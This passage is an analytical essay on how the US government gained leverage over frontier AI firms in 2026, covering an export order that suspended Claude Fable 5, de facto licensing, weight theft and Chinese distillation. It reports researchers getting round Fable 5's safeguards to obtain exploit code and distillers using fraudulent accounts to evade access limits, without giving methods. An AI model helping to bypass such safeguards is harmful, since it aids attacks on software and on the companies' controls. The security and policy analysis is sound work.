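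The Pentagon has since arranged its purchases so that no single company can put it in this position again. Michael said it had been a mistake to depend on one model, whoever made it, because the leader changes every month and the military could be tied to a company that has fallen behind. Fast depreciation gives a government a reason to keep several suppliers even when it has no dispute with any of them. Having several also lets it replace one faster, since the others have already passed the security reviews and connected their models to its systems. Next time, the Pentagon would therefore likely need less than the seven months it needed in 2026.

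No one can withhold an open-weight model that anyone can download, so if one were at the frontier, *q* would be zero. For now, open-weight models trail the frontier and mainly reduce the harm of being cut off from it. The lag hardly matters for routine office work, so *q* is already close to zero there.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that open-weight models are the best instrument of state control, because a government that holds the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies, finances or staff. This is a good argument for keeping an open-weight model in reserve. But the paper also claims that such models have already reached frontier performance, whereas measurements in 2026 found that they still lagged behind. American forces may also be unwilling to rely on the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. Two of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection,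 develop American open-weight models, which may eventually become good substitutes.

### Why companies rarely refuse together

If all the leading companies refused together, *q* would be high. But the more the others stick to such an agreement, the more each company gains by breaking it. Suppose three companies can share a government's business and earn 20 each. If all three refuse, they earn nothing, and any one of them can get the whole 60, along with the government's gratitude, by giving in. The government can also punish companies that hold out, and after the ban on Anthropic, the others knew roughly what punishment would involve.

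Companies sometimes keep to such agreements because they expect to deal with one another for years and would all suffer if the agreement collapsed. That works best when everyone can see who is cheating and nobody expects to gain a permanent advantage from it. But contracts for classified work are secret, and a supplier that connects its model to military systems first is hard to remove, as the attempt to remove Claude showed. Fast progress also gives a company that has just taken the lead a strong reason not to wait, since it may have only a few months to win a large contract before a competitor overtakes it.

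American competition law is another obstacle. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington stopped accepting new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did after about two weeks. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, that the boycott had been illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers had argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor. AI companies that together refused to support mass surveillance could say that they were making a political protest rather than asking for more money, and the Court has protected some political boycotts. But they would still be competitors agreeing on the terms of a sale, which is the sort of agreement competition authorities look for.

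Employees of rival AI companies took Anthropic's side more readily than their employers did. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Technology trade associations also filed one. OpenAI and Google supplied the Pentagon anyway. Employees' support might matter more if enough researchers were ready to resign over a contract.

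### Abbott and Thailand, 2007

In 2007 the American drug company Abbott tried something close to withholding its next models. That January, Thailand's government issued a compulsory licence on Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra, which allowed others to make or import cheap versions without Abbott's consent in return for a royalty. In March Abbott withdrew its applications to register seven new drugs in Thailand. One was Aluvia, a newer form of Kaletra that is much better suited to a hot country because it does not need refrigeration.

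Patients' groups protested around the world. In April Abbott cut the price of both versions for Thailand and dozens of other countries, from about $2,200 per patient per year to $1,000. It also offered to bring Aluvia to Thailand at the lower price if the government did not use its licence for the drug. The United States put Thailand on a list of countries with inadequate protection for intellectual property. Thailand kept the licence, issued several more for cancer drugs in January 2008, and began importing generic Kaletra from India that year.

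Abbott gave up more than Thailand did. It halved its price, and withholding its new drugs did not deter the government from licensing other companies' drugs. Merck and Sanofi, whose drugs Thailand had also licensed, did not withdraw their new products, so Abbott acted alone. But the government's decision had a downside for Thai patients, because Abbott's other new drugs did not arrive as planned.

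A compulsory licence resembles taking a copy of weights in that the company keeps its product and can still sell it elsewhere. But Kaletra remained useful for years, so Thailand could wait, whereas a state with a copied model would soon want a newer one. Abbott was also withholding a product whose design was largely public, since a patent has to explain how an invention works, and Indian manufacturers could produce a heat-stable tablet themselves. An AI company does not publish the weights of its next model, so withholding them should be a stronger threat than Abbott's, if no competitor sells something similar.

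### Meta and the European Union, 2024

Meta has withheld model weights, although from an entire market rather than from a government that had taken a copy. In June 2024, the Irish data protection regulator, which oversees Meta for the European Union, asked the company to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. The next month, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

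As Meta had said it would, it withheld the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 from the EU in September 2024, using a licence that excluded people and companies based there. The text-only versions remained available. Llama 4 came with a similar exclusion in April 2025. In May 2025 Meta began training on Europeans' posts after changing how it informed users and let them object, and the Irish regulator did not stop it. Meta got its training data by negotiating with the regulator, and both sides made concessions. The EU did not rewrite its privacy law to get the models, and it is hard to say whether withholding them influenced the negotiation.

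Meta could exclude Europe without losing sales because it was giving the Llama weights away. Europeans could also find substitutes easily. Mistral, a French company, had released Pixtral, an open-weight model that handles images, two weeks before Llama 3.2. Meta could withhold only its permission, because once anyone outside the EU had downloaded the file, a European ministry willing to break the licence could have obtained a copy from them. A company with a secret model can keep the file from a state, but it loses money for as long as it does so.

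## How can a state use a model's short life against the company?

A company that withholds a model loses sales for as long as it does so. A government can impose the same loss by forbidding the company to sell the model, even without a copy of the weights. A new AI model leads its competitors for only a few months, so every day of a ban uses up some of the time when the model is most valuable.

The government can then offer to lift the ban in return for something it wants. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned of this in an article on checking models before release. It argued that if a finished model needs only government approval to start earning revenue, an administration can demand concessions, which might serve the public at first and later become a way to restrict speech.

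### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work. According to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the administration asked the company to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and Amodei resisted.

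At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. Export controls restrict which goods and technologies people may send abroad, and letting a foreigner use a controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, wherever those people were. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

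The directive did not mention American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Checking the people who log in would not have been enough, because many businesses build Claude into their own software, which may pass on requests from foreign staff and contractors without Anthropic knowing who they are. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

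### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

The administration said it feared that hostile users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to do so, and Amazon took the finding to the White House, according to media reports summarised by Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. With the safeguards bypassed, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

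Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It later reported that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

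Anthropic was defending its own product, but its tests are good evidence that this particular finding gave attackers nothing new. The government could still have had a reason to worry. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities, so its safety depended on its safeguards, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a way to unlock a wide range of those abilities. A cautious official might have seen a small gap in the safeguards as a sign of larger ones. The government did not publish an analysis of that risk, so outsiders can check only the company's side.

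Revenge is another possible explanation, since the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic for months. Two days after the order, Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon was right to remove the company. But the Commerce Department issued the order, and within two weeks the administration had also restricted a model from OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the Pentagon.

Amazon's part in the affair suggests that AI companies also face a risk from competitors. If a report of a flaw can take a leading model off the market overnight, every company has a reason to look for flaws in its competitors' models and report them to the government. Amazon has invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells competing models. It may simply have been alarmed, and some reports suggest that it told Anthropic about the problem first.

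### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers. It blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found. But it also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic passed these to Opus 4.8. Some customers complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

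The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The company published four:

- It would give government evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help test them.
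- It would tell the government quickly about serious ways round its safeguards, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

These commitments were probably a small concession for Anthropic. It had been testing models with the government for nearly two years and described the list as partly a continuation of that work. It had also said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a fair and transparent process set by law. None of the four commitments concerned mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so this settlement did not give the Pentagon what it had demanded in February. The two sides may have agreed to other things in private, but the published terms suggest that 19 days of lost sales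 led Anthropic to cooperate more closely with the government and adopt somewhat stricter safeguards.

### What a delay costs

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading product for 127 days. If a model had the same tenure and were equally valuable each day, a 19-day delay would deprive its maker of 15 per cent of that value (19/127), and a 30-day delay 24 per cent. Fable 5 seems to have had a shorter run. According to the dates in Raschka's comparison, Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.1, by about 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5's launch. A 19-day delay would be 23 per cent of that period.

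A model's early days are usually worth more than its later ones, because its competitors are furthest behind at the start. Suppose that the value of its lead halves every 60 days whether or not the company can sell it. A delay of *d* days then destroys this share of the total:

1 − 2^(−*d*/60)

Assuming a 60-day half-life, a model loses about 20 per cent of its commercial value in 19 days and about 29 per cent in 30. With the six-month half-life used earlier for a state's copy, the losses would be only 7 and 11 per cent. A shorter half-life suits commercial value because customers can switch to a competitor's paid model long before a free one catches up.

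The same arithmetic makes it hard for a company to rely on the courts. In the dispute over the supply chain designation, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction three weeks after receiving formal notice, which is fast for a lawsuit. A model whose value halves every 60 days would have lost 22 per cent of its value by then. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the notice, by which time the loss would have been 87 per cent. Even a company certain to win an injunction after three weeks would do better to accept a one-off condition that cost it, say, 10 per cent of the model's value.

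A single ban may not be enough to make a company accept a lasting condition. Suppose the government wants something that would make every later model 2 per cent less valuable, and the company releases three models a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the condition would cost the company 60 per cent of one model's value (three times 2, divided by 0.10). A single 19-day ban costs only 20 per cent, so the company should refuse the condition and accept the ban. But if the government can impose the same ban on every new model, the company should give way, because it would otherwise lose 20 per cent of each model's value instead of 2 per cent. A threat to delay models is therefore much stronger if the government can repeat it.

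The government's leverage over any one model also shrinks while a ban lasts. After 120 days, three-quarters of the model's value is gone, so the company has little left to save by giving in. The government is strongest just before or just after a launch, and it regains that strength each time the company has a new model ready.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

The administration had been preparing a more regular way to see models early. A draft executive order described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) would have asked AI companies to share their models with the government at least 90 days before public release. If a company had to hold back a finished model for all 90 days, the model would lose 65 per cent of its value, assuming that value halves every 60 days. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised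 concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing.

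The 30 days come before the release to partners. If partners then use the model for another 30 days before general release, the public waits 60 days, which is enough to halve the model's value in the example. But a company may need some of that time for its own tests. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked with the American government, Britain's AISI and others to look for weaknesses in its safeguards. A review that runs alongside such tests may not delay the launch, so a planned review can cost the company much less than a ban on a model already on sale.

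The Commerce Department banned foreigners from Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order. Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. According to Politico, as cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, OpenAI had not planned to restrict access but did so at the White House's request. Only a small group of partners could use the model at first, and OpenAI gave the government their names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post. The company said it did not think such a process should become the "long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

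The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The limited release had lasted at least 12 days, which would have cost OpenAI 13 per cent of the model's value if it had sold nothing in that time. Its partners had access, so the real loss was probably smaller.

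The government apparently only had to ask OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the export order works as an implicit threat against every later model. The timing supports this, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway to stay on good terms with a large customer. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concludes from the restriction on GPT-5.6 that Anthropic was not a special case.

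### Licensing in practice

The government then became more involved in deciding who could use new models first. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners in their early-access programmes for cyber defence. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disputed this.

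Around 1 August the administration finished the detailed framework that the executive order had called for, but in early November it was still not public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One is a seven-page document of 31 July entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the request in September but still declined to produce the key documents.

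Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October. The article lists basic things that outsiders do not know, such as which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Some commentators on the right had already reached a similar conclusion about licensing. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary approval system for frontier models in all but name.

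"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to both models in June and July, because Fable 5 returned to general sale, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale for the first time, only after the government agreed. There is less evidence about later models, because the rules are secret and a company that quietly passed a review would have no reason to mention it.

The legal basis also looks weak. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made approval compulsory without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. Export controls give the government some statutory power, though a court might find that this use of them went too far. But a court can rule only if someone sues, and a company with a new model to sell may lose more by suing than by waiting for approval.

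Secrecy adds to the government's leverage. A company that does not know the standard may offer more than the standard requires, and it cannot easily show that a competitor got better treatment. The Center for American Progress says a president could hold back one company's model while approving another from a company in which the president's family had invested, but it gives no evidence that this has happened.

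### Who else does a delay hurt?

If the government delays every American company's models equally, their ranking and tenures stay the same. When each model comes out 30 days late, so does its successor, so the model still has 127 days as its maker's leading product. The losses of 24 and 29 per cent apply when the government delays one company but not its American competitors.

A government that wants to punish a particular company must therefore treat it worse than the others. If the company's model is 60 days ahead of the next-best one, a 19-day delay cuts the lead to 41 days, while a 90-day delay puts the competitor in front. Unequal treatment may also hurt smaller companies, even if nobody intends it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that only big companies had read the framework and that the administration had largely left open-source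 developers out of the preview.

Even a delay that applies equally to all American companies helps companies outside the system. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026. If every closed American model comes out 30 days late, it will be on sale for only about three months before a free open-weight model matches it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the American government cannot delay their release. RANE, a risk analysis company, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

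The government could try to restrict the use of open-weight models at home, but that is harder than stopping a company's sales. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow legal path for such restrictions.

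Foreign customers have a reason to leave because the June order singled them out. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst interviewed by Roytburg, expected some to turn to products from their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative to the American models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that other governments now have a strong incentive to support their own frontier models. Each new foreign supplier would make a later American ban hurt the world's users less and American companies more.

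During a ban, the company can keep selling its older models. While Fable 5 was still offline, Anthropic kept selling Opus 4.8 and released the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, as *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a blog post from that day, noted. The company therefore loses only the extra money customers would have spent if the newest model were available. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year, as Anthropic later had, takes in about $178 million a day. If 5 per cent of that depends on the newest model, a 19-day ban costs about $170 million in sales. That is more than Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth in a year, but less than 0.3 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

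A six-month ban would do much more harm, because the older models would fall behind and customers would start to leave. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a long ban might have slowed work on the next model.

In June, Anthropic was probably more worried about investors than about lost sales. It was valued at $965 billion and preparing to list its shares, so a 1 per cent fall in its valuation would have cost shareholders almost $10 billion. Roytburg wrote that investors had to consider whether the valuation allowed for a government willing to switch off the company's main product overnight. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and a company that is already public may feel less pressure to settle quickly.

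Companies can also prepare for the next order. If Anthropic could verify its customers' nationality, a ban on foreign users would stop only its foreign sales. That would still be expensive, but the company could keep serving American customers and so afford to hold out longer.

A shutdown can also hurt the government's own side. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the executives' letter, said that defenders were using the same models to find flaws in their own software. The government partly solved this on 26 June, when it let selected American companies and agencies return to Mythos 5 while the public was still waiting for Fable 5. If officials approve the list of early users for each new model, they can give their own agencies access from the start. A long delay to the public release will then hurt the government much less than the June shutdown did.

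## What changes when a foreign state takes the copy?

A company can threaten to withhold its next model only from a state that expects to get it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, for national security reasons (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026), so the Chinese government would lose no future supply by stealing the weights. It might still decide against it, because the copy would soon be ordinary, the operation might fail, and the United States might retaliate.

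### What theft is worth to an excluded state

The earlier formula becomes simpler for a state that no leading company will supply. The state gets nothing from cooperating and the withholding probability *q* no longer matters, so theft pays if:

*sa*/(*r* + λ) > *C*

Here *s* is the chance that the theft succeeds, and *C* is the cost of the operation plus any punishment the state expects. With an edge of 100 a year, a discount rate of 10 per cent and a six-month half-life, a copy is worth 67. If the theft has a one-in-four chance of success, it is worth attempting when *C* is below 17. A paying customer with a burden of 30 would risk losing a relationship worth 700 by taking the same copy.

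*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most dangerous attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state that spent $1 billion to steal one model, and was certain to succeed, would break even only if the model's edge was worth about $1.5 billion a year to it.

But an operation that takes years can't target a single model, since most models lead for only a few months. The state would want lasting access to the company's computers so it could copy each new model when it was finished. On the figures above, an uninterrupted supply of stolen models is worth 1,000, or 15 times as much as one copy. Fast depreciation therefore discourages one-time theft much more than long-term spying. It also lets a company destroy most of a spying operation's value by finding the intruder, even after the first theft.

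### How much time does a stolen copy save?

A state that steals a model's weights saves roughly the time it would otherwise have needed to get an equally good model. Any state can download the best open-weight models, so in 2026 the time saved was about four months for general work and six or seven for cyber work. The advantage also shrinks during those months. If it falls in a straight line to zero over four months, the copy is worth as much as two months of the full advantage. If the state's engineers then need six weeks to get the model running without the company's inference code, the state loses about 60 per cent of that value.

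Some researchers expect a theft to do far more damage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says adversaries who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with the measured lags, since a state can't save years by stealing a model it could match within months. The claim would be more plausible if the thief took an unreleased model, or if the best free models stopped improving.

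The warning applies more to the company's research methods than to its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state that stole a year's worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing. That would help a country short of chips, and the methods would also help with every later model it trained. They are harder to guard than a file because researchers remember them and discuss them with colleagues. Stolen weights can also reveal some of these methods, so the lag slightly understates what a thief gains.

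### RAND's security levels

In 2024 RAND published the study that companies and governments still use to discuss how well a developer protects its weights. It identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also defined five security levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, and Level 3 organised criminal groups and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop the most capable states' routine operations, and Level 5 their top-priority operations.

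Estimates of the companies' security levels vary. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier companies were between Levels 2 and 3. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly Level 3. Mehta (2026) reported in December that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 (*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). If the assessments are right, a capable state could probably steal a model for much less than $1 billion.

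Anthropic had not claimed to be safe from such a state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's security standard, which covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies and employees. Among state programmes, it covered only those that attack many targets with known techniques. Anthropic wrote that it expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by states.

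Thiergart and colleagues describe what Level 5 would require in a draft standard that drew on advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They want companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A company would keep its weights in sealed "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside. Every line out of an enclave would have a physical limit on how much data it could carry, so that even an intruder who beat every other defence could not send out all the weights quickly.

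This defence suits an asset that loses value fast. Sending a file the size of Kimi K3 over a line limited to one million bits a second would take 144 days, and by then a free model might have caught up with the stolen one. The same line could carry about 20,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little to serve millions of customers, so the method works best for models not yet on sale.

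### Has any state stolen a frontier model?

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, journalists still described such a theft as a danger rather than something that had happened.

Hackers have broken into the companies in other ways. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Bengio and colleagues mention an intrusion into the email systems of Microsoft, which holds copies of OpenAI's models.

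The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a company may never notice that its weights were copied. But states may have had little reason to risk stealing weights if they could get much of what they wanted by sending a model questions.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many carefully chosen questions, then trains its own model to answer in the same way. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights, and the resulting imitation is usually worse. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

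On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek's staff, also according to Anthropic, had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades in training. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

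Anthropic caught MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So distillers also want the newest model, but unlike a thief with one stolen file, they can start again each time the company releases a better one.

The American government then took up the companies' complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba,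 MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of ordering them.

Anthropic expanded its allegations that week to seven Chinese developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to one operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hacker News.

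China rejected the accusations each time. Its embassy called the April claims "pure slander", as quoted in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The foreign ministry called the September advisory "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry argued that distillation is a normal technique, that American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and that the United States wants to suppress competition. It also promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*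 appeared in February.

Both sides agree that distillation itself is legitimate. They disagree about whether a company may do it through false accounts and against the supplier's terms. The commerce ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, did not discuss the accounts. Some critics consider the American complaint hypocritical. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that writers and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission.

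It is harder to say how much distillation helped. The three agencies wrote that it forms the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and makes their development much faster and cheaper. Anthropic also argued that these companies' progress depends significantly on American models, but it supports limits on chip exports to China, and fast Chinese progress without American help would suggest that the limits don't work. The agencies count the extracted text in billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but developers train a model on trillions, so distillation could replace only a small part of the training data. However, the later stages of training use much less data, and good examples matter more there.

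In the advisory, the agencies included Claude Fable 5 among 18 American models they said Moonshot had distilled to train its Kimi K2 and K3 models, but Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5. It announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for 19 of those days. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but Kimi K3 must have got most of its ability elsewhere.

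If distillation did shorten the Chinese lag, it also made stealing weights less worthwhile. If American companies stopped distillation and the lag grew from four months to eight, a stolen copy would start with about twice the edge and keep an edge for twice as long, so the total benefit would be about four times as large. American companies that block distillation may therefore need better protection for their weights.

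### Who can punish the thief?

A company can do little to punish a foreign state that buys nothing from it, so it has to rely on its own government. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on the company and an order making American firms liable for hosting Chinese models. The treasury secretary said sanctions were "on the table".

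Such punishments also hurt Americans. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. A state already under heavy sanctions, such as North Korea, has less to fear from new ones. A government can retaliate only if it knows who was responsible, which is easier to work out from 24,000 fraudulent accounts than when somebody has copied a file without leaving a trace.

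### What a company owes its protector

A company may lose much less from a theft than its country does, partly because the thief is unlikely to compete with it openly. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a list of possible motives for theft, Banerjee argues that attackers would not profit from selling public access to a stolen model. But the foreign state could remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack American networks. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) reported a claim that distilled American models already support Chinese military applications.

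Better security would also slow the company's research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for research methods to involve isolated offices, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. If such rules slowed a company's work by 10 per cent, it would lose about five weeks a year to an unrestricted competitor, and a four-month lead would be gone in a little over three years. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, also notes that stronger security could cost the companies heavily. A company left to itself will therefore probably spend less on security than its government would like, which gives the government a reason to set rules or share the cost.

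The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models to protect them from theft, and a code of practice under the Act lists access controls, encryption and simulated attacks among the expected measures, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

The American companies want help that only a government can give. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers cannot see governments' classified intelligence about threats. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private employer can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign spy, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts or new laws. Anthropic wrote in February that "no company can solve this alone" and asked policymakers for a coordinated response. New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that the administration promised in April to share intelligence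 with the companies. The September advisory recommended more sharing in both directions, according to MeriTalk. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing in April, urged the government to act before new kinds of theft appear.

The government can ask for something in return for protecting an American company, such as early access to its models or a say in who works on them. It already got early access from Anthropic in the settlement that ended the June export order. But if a company refused, a threat to leave it undefended would not be very credible. If China stole Claude, the Pentagon would suffer too, whatever it thought of Anthropic. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, signed the advisory defending Anthropic and its competitors while the Pentagon was removing Claude and defending its supply chain designation of Anthropic in court.

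The government gets more leverage from protection that it has to renew. If everyone who handles a frontier model needed a government clearance, officials could slow down the next model by delaying or withdrawing clearances, and they could describe this as caution. Many of a company's researchers may be foreign citizens, who would find a clearance hardest to get. A two-month delay might halve the company's lead over open-weight models.

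Government protection also makes it easier for the government itself to take a copy. If its employees inspect the enclaves, test the defences and approve the equipment, they learn where the weights are and how to run them. That lowers the cost *C* and makes a secret copy harder to detect. A company worried about both China and its own government might prefer that private auditors check its security and that the government provide only intelligence and vetting.

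Chinese companies are in a similar position. In July, officials in Beijing were considering a national security law against AI theft and met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to their technology (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*). A company that usually publishes its weights doesn't need to protect those files, but it may want to guard its methods and unreleased models.

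### Weights in foreign data centres

If an American company stores its weights in a data centre abroad, the host government may be able to take them without spies, by sending police to the building or ordering the local operator to cooperate. The company can't move the data centre once it is built, which makes it like Vernon's mine, but it can erase the weights remotely if it still controls the machines and acts before the police do.

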